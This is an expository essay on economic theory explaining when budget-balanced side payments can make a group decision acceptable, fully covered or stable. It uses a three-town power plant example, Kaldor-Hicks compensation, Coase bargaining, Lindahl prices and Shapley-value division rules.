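# Budget-balanced side payments that support a collective choice

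## What does it mean for side payments to support a collective choice?

A side payment is money that one member of a group pays another over a group decision. When a decision leaves some members worse off, those who gain pay those who lose in return for their going along with it. The payments are budget-balanced when they sum to zero, with no outside subsidy and nothing left over. Economists study side payments in social choice theory, which deals with how a group gets from its members' preferences to a single decision, and in mechanism design, which deals with the rules (voting procedures, auctions, contracts) that lead self-interested people to a good decision.

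Theorists usually start from small cases. *Social choice with transfers* (Curello and Jindani, 2026) begins with a government that has money for one power plant to serve two cities, each of which would benefit more from a different site. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) begins with two sisters who have inherited a firm and must sell it, merge it or reorganise it. In both cases the members disagree about what to do, but they all value money, which gives them something to trade.

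### Options, values and transfers

Suppose three towns must decide whether to build a power plant, and where. They can choose no plant (N), a plant at site A, or a plant at site B. If they fail to agree, nobody builds anything, so N is the *default*. The value of each option to each town, in millions, is as follows.

| Option | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, no plant (default) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
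| A, plant at site A | 14 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| B, plant at site B | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |

Each entry in the table is a *value* u_i(a), the amount of money option a is worth to participant i before any payment. Only the differences between a town's values matter. Town 1 has values of 14 at A and 4 at N, so it would pay up to 10 million to have the plant at A rather than no plant. The sum of everyone's values for option a is its *total value* SW(a), which economists call social welfare.

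Site A has the highest total value, but towns 2 and 3 would each lose 1 if the plant went there. If either of them can block the decision, the plant will not go there. But town 1 gains 10, so it can promise to pay 1 to town 2 and 1 to town 3 if the group chooses A. The *transfers* at A are then (−2, +1, +1), and the towns end up with (12, 4, 4). Towns 2 and 3 are as well off as they would be with no plant, and town 1 still gains 8.

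A *transfer scheme* τ is a list of what each participant receives (a positive number) or pays (a negative number) at each option the group might choose. A participant's *payoff* is value plus transfer:

U_i(a) = u_i(a) + τ_i(a).

*Budget balance* requires the transfers at every option to sum to zero. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, builds such transfers from promises between pairs of participants. Participant i promises to pay participant j c_{i→j}(a) if option a wins, and i's net transfer at a is everything others have promised to i minus everything i has promised to others. Each promise adds to the recipient's transfer and subtracts the same amount from the payer's, so the transfers sum to zero. Participants make these promises before they vote, and Kavner assumes that the promises for the winning option are binding.

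The payments must depend on which option the group chooses, because a payment made regardless of the decision makes the recipient richer without changing how it ranks the options. Suppose that town 1 gave each of its neighbours 1 million whatever the group decided. The payoffs would be (2, 5, 5) at N and (12, 4, 4) at A, and towns 2 and 3 would still prefer N to A by 1, as before.

The payoff formula assumes *quasi-linear utility*, which means that a unit of money adds the same amount to a person's utility whatever the group chooses and however rich the person is. Because money keeps its worth when it passes between people, and because the transfers cancel, the payoffs at any option always add up to that option's total value. Side payments can redistribute the 20 available at A among the towns, but they cannot increase it. The assumption also gives each town a single number for each gain.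 In general, the most that a person would pay for a change can differ from the least that the same person would take to forgo it, as Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, shows with the two standard measures of consumer's surplus. Under quasi-linear utility the two amounts are equal. The assumption is probably a fair approximation for three town councils and a few million, but it may be a bad one for a poor household facing the loss of its home.

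Terms vary across the literature. Funaki and colleagues apply "balanced-budget" to prices that sum to zero across the options. One sister sets these prices, and the other picks an option and pays its price. The money that passes between the sisters would cancel out whatever the prices were, so this restriction is separate from the one defined above. In *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026), "payoff" excludes transfers and "utility" includes them.

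### Acceptable, fully covered, stable

"Supporting" a choice with payments can mean at least three things, and a scheme that satisfies one may fail another. The *chosen option*, b, is the option the group wants to support.

The weakest requirement is that b be *acceptable*, meaning that every participant's payoff at b is at least as high as at the default. The transfers (−2, +1, +1) make A acceptable to the three towns. Kavner gives an example with five participants and two options. The default is worth (4, 1, 3, 2, 3) to them and the alternative (2, 1, 2, 1, 11), so one participant gains 8, three lose a total of 4, and one is indifferent. If the gainer pays the three losers 4 in total to cover their losses, the payoffs at the alternative become (4, 1, 3, 2, 7), and nobody prefers the default.

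With only two options the matter could rest there. The towns have a third, and town 2 would much rather have it. Under (−2, +1, +1) town 2 gets 4 with the plant at A, whereas a plant at B would give it 10. *Full coverage* is the stronger demand that, after transfers, every participant like b at least as much as every other option:

U_i(b) ≥ U_i(a) for every participant i and every option a.

There are two ways to get full coverage. Town 1 can pay more at A, with transfers of (−8, +7, +1) that produce payoffs of (6, 10, 4), and no town then prefers another option. Or the payments at A can stay as they were and the towns can add a payment at B. If town 2 promises town 1 a payment of 6 if the group chooses B, the payoffs at B become (8, 4, 4), and no town prefers them to the (12, 4, 4) at A. It is hard to see why town 2 would sign, since it would give up its best prospect for nothing. But this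 scheme still meets the definition of full coverage, which does not distinguish between the two schemes.

Full coverage implies acceptability, because the default is one of the options. (This assumes that no money changes hands at the default, as none does at N. Otherwise a town could seem content with A only because it had promised a ruinous payment if the talks broke down.) Acceptability does not imply full coverage, and even a payment that looks reasonable may fall short of it. In Curello and Jindani's two-city problem, the better site is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2, and the other site is worth 2 and 4. They conclude that, when everyone knows these values, it is fair for city 1 to pay 1 to city 2. City 2 then ends up with 3, but it would still prefer the other site without any payment, which would give it 4. This is not an objection to their answer, because the payment was meant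 to be fair, not to win a vote.

Whether the difference matters in practice depends on how the group decides. Under the *consensus rule*, an option wins only if everyone ranks it first, and otherwise the default stands. With (−2, +1, +1) at A and no other transfers, if the towns rank honestly, town 1 ranks A first and town 2 ranks B first. Neither option wins, so the towns get N, even though they all find A at least as good as N. With (−8, +7, +1), all three can honestly rank A first if they break ties in its favour.

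The arrangement must also be *stable*, meaning that no group of participants, whether one town or all of them, can profitably undo it by changing votes and promises together. This is usually formalized as a *strong equilibrium*, a state from which no group can move together so that none of its members loses and at least one gains. (Some authors require that all of them gain.) Full coverage does not guarantee stability. If the towns decide by majority in the scheme where town 2 has promised to pay 6 at B, town 2 can withdraw that promise and offer town 3 a payment of 1 if the group chooses B. The payoffs at B are then (2, 9, 5). Towns 2 and 3 each expected 4 at A, so both vote for B and win two to one. Under the consensus rule the same manoeuvre fails, because town 1 will not rank B first, so the default stands and town 2 is back at 4. Kavner proves the general point and gives an exact condition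 for the existence of a voting rule under which a group could overturn a fully covered option.

A group can also undo an arrangement without changing the decision. Suppose that town 1 has promised (−10, +8, +2) at A, for payoffs of (4, 11, 5). Every town ranks A first. If town 1 cuts each promise by 1, every town will still rank A first, so nothing stops it from doing so, and the payoffs become (6, 10, 4). Stability therefore concerns the payments as well as the option. To judge it, one has to know the voting rule and who is free to change which promise, in addition to the transfers.

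### Compensation that could be paid and compensation that is paid

The idea that gainers might compensate losers entered modern economics through a debate in the 1930s over Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had helped consumers of bread and harmed landowners. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call the repeal a gain for the whole community only by treating all the people affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no such comparison was necessary, because it was enough to show that the rest of the community could compensate the landlords in full and still be better off. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, adopted the same test a few months later, defining an improvement as a reorganisation that "will allow of compensation being paid" and still show a net advantage. Coase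 (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, examined whether the parties would strike such a bargain themselves. Mechanism design studies whether a rule can bring about the right decision. Leonid Hurwicz initiated the field, and Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson developed it further, according to the Nobel *Press release* on their prize.

Kaldor and Hicks required only that compensation be *possible*. By their test A is better than N even if town 1 pays nobody, because its gain of 10 would more than cover its neighbours' total loss of 2. Towns 2 and 3 would still finish with 3 each instead of 4. Economists call this a potential Pareto improvement. An actual Pareto improvement leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, which happens here only if town 1 compensates the others. Kaldor held that whether the landlords should in fact receive anything was a political question, on which an economist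 as such could hardly pronounce. Hicks agreed that no generally acceptable principle settled this question of distribution. But he wrote that past reforms had mostly gone through without compensation, so that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". He urged economists to consider each reform together with a measure to compensate those it hurt, and to take into account any production lost through that measure.

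Possible compensation is disputed as a test of public policy, and it does little to get a group to agree. Town 2 has no reason to vote for a plant at A just because town 1 *could* pay it. Support in any of the senses above requires actual payment, or at least a promise that becomes binding once the group has chosen.

Coase gave a reason to expect that people would often arrange the payments themselves. In one of his examples, a farmer grows a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, and a neighboring cattle-raiser must pay for the $3 worth of it that his animals destroy. The farmer makes $2 with or without the damage, so he would leave the land uncultivated for anything over $2. The cattle-raiser would pay anything under $3 to have him do so, so both can gain from a bargain. Coase then considered what happens if the cattle-raiser is not liable. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops.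 If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping the steer. If he is not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to do without it, and he gives up that money by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 in both cases, and the herd is the same size.

The law changes who pays whom because it settles what each party can fall back on if they do not agree. The default does the same for the towns. If it had been B instead of N, town 1 would have had to pay 7 to town 2 and 1 to town 3 to make A acceptable, and would have kept 6 instead of 12. The plant would still go to A. Medema (2020) states the theorem that grew out of Coase's article as follows: if people are rational and transacting costs nothing, they will reach an efficient allocation whoever holds the rights at the start. For the allocation to be the same whoever holds them, further conditions are needed, roughly that utility is quasi-linear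 and that nobody is too poor to act on what they value.

Transacting costs something, as Coase insisted. Somebody has to find the other parties, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs the towns more than 8, the total advantage of A over N, they will rationally stay with no plant.

Private information is a further obstacle. The Nobel Foundation's page on *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* for 2007 gives the example of a bridge. It is hard to know whether the benefits exceed the cost, because only the people concerned know what the bridge is worth to them, and they have reasons not to tell. The towns would face the same difficulty if nobody could check their values. Town 2 loses 1 from a plant at A, but it could claim to lose 6 and ask for that much. If town 3 also claims 6, the total is 12, which is more than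 the 10 that town 1 would gain, so town 1 refuses and nobody builds the plant.

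## When do the winners gain enough to compensate everyone else?

Suppose that everyone knows what each option is worth to each town, so nobody can exaggerate a loss. Budget-balanced payments can then support an option if and only if its total value is at least as large as a certain other sum. That sum depends on whether the option must beat only the default or every other option too, and on when the towns can make payments.

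### Beating the default

Balanced transfers can make b acceptable against a default d exactly when

SW(b) ≥ SW(d). (1)

Condition (1) is necessary. If some balanced transfers make b acceptable, then u_i(b) + τ_i(b) ≥ u_i(d) for every participant i. The transfers sum to zero, so adding these inequalities over all participants gives SW(b) ≥ SW(d).

Condition (1) is sufficient because the group can first pay each participant u_i(d) − u_i(b), which leaves everyone exactly as well off as under the default. Losers receive the amount of their loss, and gainers, whose payment is negative, hand over their whole gain. This leaves the group with a surplus of SW(b) − SW(d). It can return the surplus to the participants in any non-negative shares, so that the transfers sum to zero and nobody is worse off than under the default.

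For a plant at A, the first step gives transfers of (−10, +1, +1) and a surplus of 8. If town 1 gets the whole surplus back, the transfers become the (−2, +1, +1) of the earlier example. If the plant were worth only 5 to town 1, the total would be 11 with the plant at A and 12 with no plant, so no transfers among the towns could make A acceptable to all three. A government that wanted the plant there would have to add at least 1 from outside.

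Condition (1) is the Kaldor-Hicks test for people with quasi-linear utility. Several candidates often pass it. Site B, with a total of 16, also passes because town 2 gains 6 and can pay town 1 the 2 it loses, while town 3 neither gains nor loses. So the towns can make either site acceptable, and (1) does not help them choose between the two.

### Beating every other option

For full coverage, b has to beat the rival options as well as the default. Suppose that participants can promise transfers at every option, including those that the group will reject. Then full coverage of b is possible exactly when b has the highest total value:

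SW(b) ≥ SW(a) for every option a. (2)

Necessity again follows by adding up. If U_i(b) ≥ U_i(a) for everyone, then the payoffs at b sum to at least as much as the payoffs at a, and because transfers cancel at each option these sums are SW(b) and SW(a). For sufficiency, pick any payoffs at b that sum to SW(b), and at every other option set

U_i(a) = U_i(b) − (SW(b) − SW(a))/n,

where n is the number of participants. Everybody then does worse at a than at b by the same amount, which is an equal share of what the group as a whole would lose by choosing a. The payoffs at a sum to SW(b) − (SW(b) − SW(a)) = SW(a), so the transfers that produce them, τ_i(a) = U_i(a) − u_i(a), sum to zero.

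If applied to every option, the formula would also move money at the default, where transfers must be zero. This can be fixed by making no transfers at the default, choosing payoffs at b that everyone finds acceptable, and using the formula only for the remaining options. Such payoffs at b exist by (1), because b's total is at least as high as the default's.

In the towns example, the payoffs at A are (12, 4, 4). B is worth 4 less in total, so each town should get 4/3 less there, which gives payoffs of about (10.67, 2.67, 2.67). To produce them, town 2 promises to pay 7.33 and town 3 promises to pay 1.33, both to town 1, if the group chooses B. These payments are larger than necessary, since a single promise of 6 from town 2 was also enough. No promises could make every town prefer B. Payoffs there sum to 16 and payoffs at A sum to 20, so at least one town always does better at A. Similarly,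 Kavner concludes that an option without the highest total payoff cannot win in a strong equilibrium under any voting rule that treats voters alike, never penalises an option for gaining support and always names a single winner. This is because all the participants together could switch to a better option and share the gain.

Economists know such transfers as Lindahl prices. Lindahl proposed in 1919 that each person pay an individual price for a public good, set so that everyone wants the same amount of it. Mas-Colell (1980), in *Efficiency and Decentralization in the Pure Theory of Public Goods*, replaced the amount with a set of projects that need not be ordered by size, and gave each person a price for each project. He called these price lists valuation functions. *Characterizations of equilibrium allocations in an economy with public goods* (2025) points out that ordinary taxes and subsidies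 are special cases of them. A transfer scheme is a set of such price lists with the signs reversed, so participant i's price for option a is −τ_i(a).

*Public Goods, Social Alternatives, and the Lindahl-VCG Relationship* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2025) studies the version closest to the towns' problem. Its model has a finite list of options, people with quasi-linear utility, and a firm that bears the cost of producing whichever option the group picks. In its example, Erik can write a paper at a cost of 4, and the paper is worth 3 to Paul and 2 to William. Prices support the paper if Paul pays at most 3, William pays at most 2, and the payments total at least 4. For example, Paul could pay 2.50 and William 1.75. If Erik counts as a participant for whom the paper is worth −4, its total value is 1, against 0 for no paper, so (2) holds.

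Delacrétaz and colleagues prove that Lindahl prices exist for every such problem, and that prices which support one efficient option support every efficient option. In their existence proof, each person's price for an option equals its value to that person. Everyone is then indifferent among the options, and the firm, which collects the total value and pays the cost, prefers the option that maximizes the difference.

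The towns have no firm to keep the takings, but they could hand the money back in equal shares. Each town would then end up with a third of the group's total value, SW(a)/3, which is 4 with no plant, 6.67 with a plant at A and 5.33 with a plant at B. This is the formula above with equal payoffs at b. The highest total is enough because each town gets an equal share of the total and so prefers the option that makes it largest.

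The argument depends on being able to set a different price for every person at every option. Delacrétaz and colleagues show that even a small restriction on prices can break the result. Suppose that a firm can make two identical objects, at a cost of 8 for one or 9 for both, and that the two buyers value an object at 6 and 4. Making both is efficient, since they are worth 10 together, and prices of 5.50 and 3.50 support it. But if both buyers must pay the same price, no price works, because the second buyer will pay at most 4 and the firm needs at least 4.50 from each buyer to cover its cost.

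### Paying only if the chosen option wins

A more common restriction concerns when people pay. In the simplest contract, town 1 pays its neighbours if the group chooses A, and otherwise no money changes hands. If transfers are possible only at b, full coverage of b requires

SW(b) ≥ the sum over i of the largest u_i(a) among options other than b. (3)

The proof repeats the one for (1), with each participant's own best alternative in place of the default. Without transfers at a rival option a, participant i's payoff there is u_i(a). So i must get at least m_i at b, where m_i is the largest u_i(a) over the rival options. Summing over the participants gives (3). Conversely, if (3) holds, paying each participant m_i − u_i(b) plus a non-negative share of what is left over supports b.

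Town 1's best alternative to A is no plant, which is worth 4 to it. Town 2's is a plant at B, worth 10, and town 3 gets 4 from either. These values sum to 18, and A has a total of 20, so A passes with a surplus of 2. Town 1 must pay at least 7 to town 2 and at least 1 to town 3, and the towns can divide the remaining 2 as they like.

Now let town 2's value for B rise from 10 to 13. The total at B rises to 19, which is below the total of 20 at A, so A remains the best option for the group and (2) still holds. But the best alternatives now sum to 4 + 13 + 4 = 21, so (3) fails. Town 1 would have to pay 10 to town 2 and 1 to town 3, a total of 11, but the plant at A is worth only 10 more to town 1 than no plant.

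Condition (3) is stricter than (2) because it compares b with a sum that no single option delivers. The group cannot both leave town 1 without a plant and build one at B for town 2, yet (3) requires A to be worth as much as both together. If there are only two options, everyone has the same alternative and all three conditions coincide. With more options and more people, the gap can be very large. Suppose each of ten people has a pet project worth 5 to them and nothing to anyone else, a shared project is worth 2 to each person, and doing nothing is worth nothing. The shared project is worth 20 in total and each pet project 5, so (2) holds easily, but (3) fails because it requires the shared project to be worth 50.

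### What promises at rejected options accomplish

The ten people can solve their problem without paying anyone. Each promises to pay the others a total of 3 if his or her own pet project wins. The owner of a winning pet project would then keep 2, the same as he or she would get from the shared project, and the other nine would get 1/3 each. Everyone therefore likes the shared project at least as much as any other, and no money changes hands if the group chooses it.

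The towns can do something similar when B is worth 13 to town 2. Town 1 promises to pay 8 to town 2 and 1 to town 3 if the group chooses A, which makes the payoffs at A (5, 11, 4). Town 2 would still get 13 at B, so it promises to pay 2 to town 1 if the group chooses B, which makes the payoffs at B (4, 11, 4). No town then prefers B to A.

A promise of this kind makes the rejected option worse for the person who wants it and, because the transfers balance, better for somebody else. The scheme works only if the recipients preferred b by enough to begin with that the money doesn't make them prefer the rejected option. Take the payoffs (12, 4, 4) at A. Town 2 prefers B by 9, so it has to give up at least 9 there. Town 1 gets 12 at A and only 2 at B, so it can receive up to 10 at B without preferring B to A. The difference between 10 and 9 equals the difference between the total at A and the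 total at B. If B had the larger total, town 2 would have to give up more than the others could receive without preferring B.

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies unpaid promises in a different setting, where an outsider wants to steer players in a game whose rules the outsider cannot change. In one example, two users each choose between a fast service provider and a slow one. A user alone gets 6 on the fast provider or 4 on the slow one, but if they share a provider, each gets only 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other user does, user 1 now does better on the fast provider and user 2 does better on the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays nothing.

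Monderer and Tennenholtz also prove that the cost of securing any given outcome in this way is the sum of the most that each player could gain by switching alone from that outcome. The cost is zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by switching alone. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, note that the outsider in the end does not have to put its own money at risk. This depends on the players believing the promises. The towns must also believe each other's promises, because nobody will ever see town 2 keep its promise at B.

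A town that promises money at its favourite option also weakens its own position at the chosen one, even though it never pays that money. If B is worth 13 to town 2 and it promises 2 there, it needs 11 at A to like A as much as B. If it promises 9, it needs only 4. An outsider who can only add money does not have this problem. Kavner's algorithm for building a stable scheme also sets transfers at options that the group never chooses, so these transfers matter for more than whether a stable scheme exists.

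### When the options form a continuum

Many choices, such as the size of a facility, a tax rate or the date a rule takes effect, can vary by any amount. Ferraz and Mantilla (2023), in *A mechanism for the efficient provision of Potential Pareto public goods*, consider a facility that benefits a community but harms whoever hosts it, where the group must choose both the site and the size. The proof of (2) did not depend on the number of options, so it still works as long as some option has the highest total.

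On a continuum, however, condition (3) becomes useless if values change smoothly. A participant whose favourite is not b can point to that favourite, and one whose favourite is b can point to options that are almost as good. The right-hand side of (3) is therefore the sum of everyone's highest possible value, which b can match only if it is everyone's favourite. Unless the members already agree, full coverage on a continuum requires promises at options that the group will not choose.

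Lindahl prices supply them. Ghosal and Woźny (2024), in *Lindahl meets Condorcet?*, used them to ask when a policy that wins a majority vote could also win unanimous consent. They call a policy a Condorcet winner if no rival can gather the required majority against it; "majority winner" will do here. In their first case a policy q is a number between 0 and 1, and each voter has a favourite t. The favourites are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with one voter exactly in the middle, and voter t's utility is

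u_t(q) = −(q − t)².

The utility is zero at the voter's favourite policy, t, and falls faster the further the policy is from it. In a majority vote the median voter's favourite, 1/2, beats every rival. The price per unit of q that supports a policy q* is each voter's marginal utility at q*, which is 2t − 2q*. It is positive for people who want more than q* and negative for people who want less, who are therefore paid when q rises. The prices average 1 − 2q* across voters, which is zero only if q* = 1/2. At that policy voter t's price is 2t − 1. Ghosal and Woźny also give each voter a fixed income of t − 1/2, which is what the policy 1/2 costs at that price, and these incomes also sum to zero.

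The utilities in this case are not amounts of money, but suppose that they were. Income minus payment then gives voter t a net transfer of (2t − 1)(1/2 − q), and the payoff works out as

U_t(q) = −(t − 1/2)² − (q − 1/2)².

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is the same for every voter and is highest at q = 1/2. So every voter now likes 1/2 best, which is full coverage. Each voter loses exactly (q − 1/2)² when the policy moves from 1/2 to q, which is the total loss divided by the number of voters. The Lindahl prices therefore give the same formula used to prove (2). With three voters, a move from 0.5 to 0.8 looks like this.

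| Voter's favourite | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 | Transfer at 0.8 | Payoff at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | −0.64 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.04 | −0.30 | −0.34 |

Each voter ends up 0.09 worse off than at 0.5, including the one who wanted a higher policy. At 0.5, nobody pays or receives anything.

The median wins unanimous support here partly because it is also the average of the favourites, which is where total value is highest with these utilities. Suppose the three favourites were 0, 0.2 and 1. The median, 0.2, would still win any majority vote, but the total value there is −0.68, against −0.56 at the average, 0.4. By (2), no balanced transfers of real money could make everyone like 0.2 best.

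Ghosal and Woźny nevertheless find that Lindahl prices can support 0.2, or any other policy on a line that has some voters' favourites on each side of it. The two results are compatible because voters in their main model care only about the policy. Money is useful only for buying it, so a price needs only the right sign. With a price of +1 and an income of 0.2, the voter at 1 cannot afford a policy above 0.2. With a price of −1 and an income of −0.2, the voter at 0 cannot afford one below 0.2. The voter at 1 would give up more for a higher policy than the voter at 0 would need to accept it, but has no money that the voter at 0 could use.

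*Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) deals with groups whose members cannot pay each other. Everyone gets one unit of token money and faces personal prices for the options. In one example, half of a town wants project A and half wants project B. For each inhabitant, the favoured project has a price of 2 tokens and the other is free, so one token buys a half chance of the favourite. Everyone therefore chooses the same even lottery. The prices produce agreement by limiting the chance of the favoured project that each person can buy, and nobody receives compensation.

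Ghosal and Woźny show that a policy can still be supported after adding a good that everyone values as money, under a suitable balance condition, provided this good also has a personal price for each voter. They note that an equilibrium may not exist if its price is the same for all. A common price is the natural assumption for towns that pay each other in one currency, so (2) is the relevant test for them.

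When policies have several dimensions, side payments can fail in new cases, even with personal prices for everything. An earlier theorem guaranteed Lindahl prices for a policy if, however one divides the voters into two groups, some other policy is better for everyone in the first group. No majority winner can meet this requirement, because a policy that a large enough group prefers would defeat it. Ghosal and Woźny therefore replace it with a weaker condition, balancedness. Suppose an arrow runs from the policy towards each voter's favourite. Lindahl prices exist if one can rescale the arrows, keeping every length positive, so that they cancel out. This is possible whenever the policy is a weighted average of all the favourites with every weight positive, which they interpret as a political compromise.

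Balancedness can hold even when there is no majority winner. Suppose three voters have favourites at (−1, −2), (4, 0) and (−1, 4), and must choose among A = (0, 0), B = (3, −2) and C = (2, 3). By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, C to A, and B to C. Yet the arrows from A to the three favourites sum to zero when stretched by 8, 3 and 4 respectively, so Lindahl prices can support A. Real money could also support A among these three options if each voter's loss in money were the squared distance from their favourite. The total loss is 38 at A, 57 at C and 73 at B, so (2) holds. Payments made only at A would not be enough, because the voters' losses at their best alternatives to A sum to 31, which is less than the total loss of 38 at A.

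A majority winner and Lindahl prices are also sure to occur together in one case. Plott showed in 1967 that a policy is a majority winner if it is one voter's favourite and the remaining voters divide into pairs who want to move policy in exactly opposite directions. In the revised version of *Decentralizing Condorcet winners via Lindahl equilibrium* (2025), Ghosal and Woźny observe that these opposing directions cancel pair by pair, so Lindahl prices exist too.

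The prices may not exist when the policy lies on the edge of the area that the favourites span. Let 45 per cent of voters have their favourite at (−1, 0), 45 per cent at (1, 0) and 10 per cent at (0, 1), and consider the policy (0, 0). If it takes more than 55 per cent to overturn a policy, no alternative can defeat it. But the small group's arrow points upwards and no arrow points down, so no stretching makes the arrows cancel, and Ghosal and Woźny find that no Lindahl prices support the policy. Payments in real money cannot support it either. If losses are again squared distances, a small move upwards benefits the 10 per cent and harms the other 90 per cent very little, and total value is highest at (0, 0.1).

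## How should the gain be divided once the losers are made whole?

Once town 1 has covered its neighbours' losses, a plant at A leaves the three towns a surplus of 8 million to share. Any division that leaves every town with a total payoff of at least 4 million is acceptable, such as (12, 4, 4), (6, 10, 4) or (5, 5, 10). The towns could bargain over the division, but economists have mostly asked which division would be fair, assuming that everyone knows the values.

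### Leaving the surplus with the donors

Under *exact compensation*, those who gain pay the losers what they lose and keep the rest, which gives the towns (12, 4, 4). Kavner's example with five participants follows this rule too.

One argument for this rule is that it compensates the losers in full and leaves the surplus to the participant whose high value for A created it. Another is that it requires the smallest payments that make A acceptable. Donors can sometimes undo a more generous division by promising less, but they cannot reduce these payments without losing someone's consent.

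However, the rule does not settle how several gainers should share the bill. It also makes compensation depend on how the group bundles its decisions. Suppose that town 2 loses 1 from the plant but would gain 5 from a planned airport. If the towns decide on the two projects separately, town 2 is owed 1 for the plant. If they vote on a single package, town 2 gains 4 overall and is owed nothing. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore influence who gets paid.

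Moulin (1987), in *The Pure Compensation Problem*, examined a harsher rule for choices between two options, called laissez-faire. The group takes the efficient decision and no money changes hands, so the towns would end up with (14, 3, 3), and any neighbour with a veto would block the decision. He derives the rule from the No Subsidy axiom, which requires that no group of participants would be worse off if the others were absent.

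### Equal gains over the default

Another rule gives every participant their default payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. Each town then gets 4 + 8/3, or about 6.67, and town 1 pays 3.67 to each neighbour. The argument for this rule is strongest when everyone has a veto, because the gain then depends equally on each participant's consent. Town 3 can stop the plant as easily as town 1 can, and the group would lose the same 8 either way.

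The division need not start from the default. Funaki, Koriyama and Nakada (2025), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, study groups that have agreed on benchmark payoffs which add up to more or less than the total available, and look for a single method of correcting the difference, whatever the benchmarks. One axiom gives participants with the same benchmark the same payoff. Another makes each participant's payoff depend only on their own benchmark and the total of all the benchmarks. Together with a monotonicity condition, these axioms allow only two methods, sharing the difference equally or in proportion to the benchmarks.

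Proportional sharing does not suit groups whose members have quasi-linear utility. Adding 10 to each of town 2's values would not change its preferences, but it would raise its default from 4 to 14 while the others' stayed at 4. Proportional sharing would then raise town 2's gain from 2.67 to about 5.09, while equal sharing would leave it at 2.67.

The benchmark can matter more than the method. In the same 1987 paper, Moulin considered an egalitarian rule that starts from each person's average value across the two options. In a choice between only N and A, the averages are (9, 3.5, 3.5), and splitting the remaining 4 equally brings the payoffs to about (10.33, 4.83, 4.83). He supports this rule with an axiom called Agreement, which says that if one person's preferences change, the others should either all welcome the change or all regret it.

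Curello and Jindani discuss another of Moulin's rules, which starts each person at the value of their favourite option. For the towns this is (14, 10, 4), which adds up to 28. That is 8 more than they have to share, so each gives up 2.67. Town 3 ends with 1.33, a third of what it would have with no plant. Curello and Jindani object that such rules can affect people who have nothing at stake. If two options are worth (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to three people, the first person is indifferent, but this rule makes that person pay 1/3.

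The rule of equal gains over the default has a milder version of the same feature. The second participant in Kavner's example neither gains nor loses from the change, but an equal split of the surplus of 4 would give that participant 0.8. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the participant can veto the change. If the group needs their agreement, they can ask for payment in return, even with no stake in the outcome.

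### Claims for the option not chosen

The rules that start from the default give no weight to town 2's wish for a plant at B. Town 2 might object that the group is asking it to give up 10, so repaying a loss of 1 is not enough.

Green (1983), in *A Theory of Bargaining with Monetary Transfers*, posed the problem in a form that allows for this complaint. In his version, a rule takes the list of payoffs that the group could reach without transfers and returns one division of the highest total. No option on the list is treated as the default. Chambers and Green (2004), in *Additive rules for the quasi-linear bargaining problem*, explain that members owe one another compensation because a decision can be good for some of them but inefficient for the group.

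To turn this into numbers, define the *claim* of a group S as the most its members could get in total if the choice were made for them alone:

c(S) = the largest value, over all options a, of the sum of u_j(a) for j in S.

The *stand-alone game* assigns every group its claim. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide what a coalition earns, then pays each participant the average amount by which they raise the claims of others:

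ψ_i = (1/n) × the sum over S of [c(S ∪ {i}) − c(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|).

Here S runs over every group that leaves out i, including the empty group, whose claim is zero. C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such groups with |S| members. The formula averages what i adds to groups of each size, then averages over the sizes.

The smallest case is Curello and Jindani's power plant, which is worth 8 to city 1 and 2 to city 2 at site A, and 2 to city 1 and 4 to city 2 at site B. City 1 alone can claim 8, city 2 alone can claim 4, and together they can claim 10. City 1 adds 8 on its own and 10 − 4 = 6 when it joins city 2, for an average of 7. City 2 adds 4 on its own and 10 − 8 = 2 when it joins city 1, for an average of 3. The plant therefore goes to site A, and city 1 pays 1 to city 2, which leaves them with 7 and 3.

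They defend the rule by arguing that current practice ignores what people gave up. European Union and United States frameworks require the parties to split the costs of shared energy infrastructure in proportion to their benefits, but those benefits do not include what a party would have gained from a plan that nobody pursued.

The same issue arises when three siblings inherit equal shares of a house that is worth 300, 270 and 240 to them. Usually, one sibling buys out the others at the market value. If that is 240, the first sibling pays 80 to each of the others and is left with a net value of 140. The Shapley value of the stand-alone game gives the three siblings 125, 95 and 80. Because the second sibling also values the house above its market price, that sibling gets 15 more than in a market buyout.

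### Six axioms

Many other rules would also compensate people for forgone options. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Curello and Jindani prove that the Shapley value of the stand-alone game is the only one that satisfies six axioms:

1. Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the highest total value that any option offers.
2. Anonymity: if participants swap all their values, they swap payoffs.
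3. The dummy property: someone who gets zero in every efficient allocation receives zero.
4. Continuity: a small change in values changes payoffs by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
5. Additivity: if two problems do not affect each other, solving them together gives the same result as solving them separately and adding up.
6. Monotonicity: if an option becomes better for one participant and stays the same for everyone else, that participant does not end up worse off.

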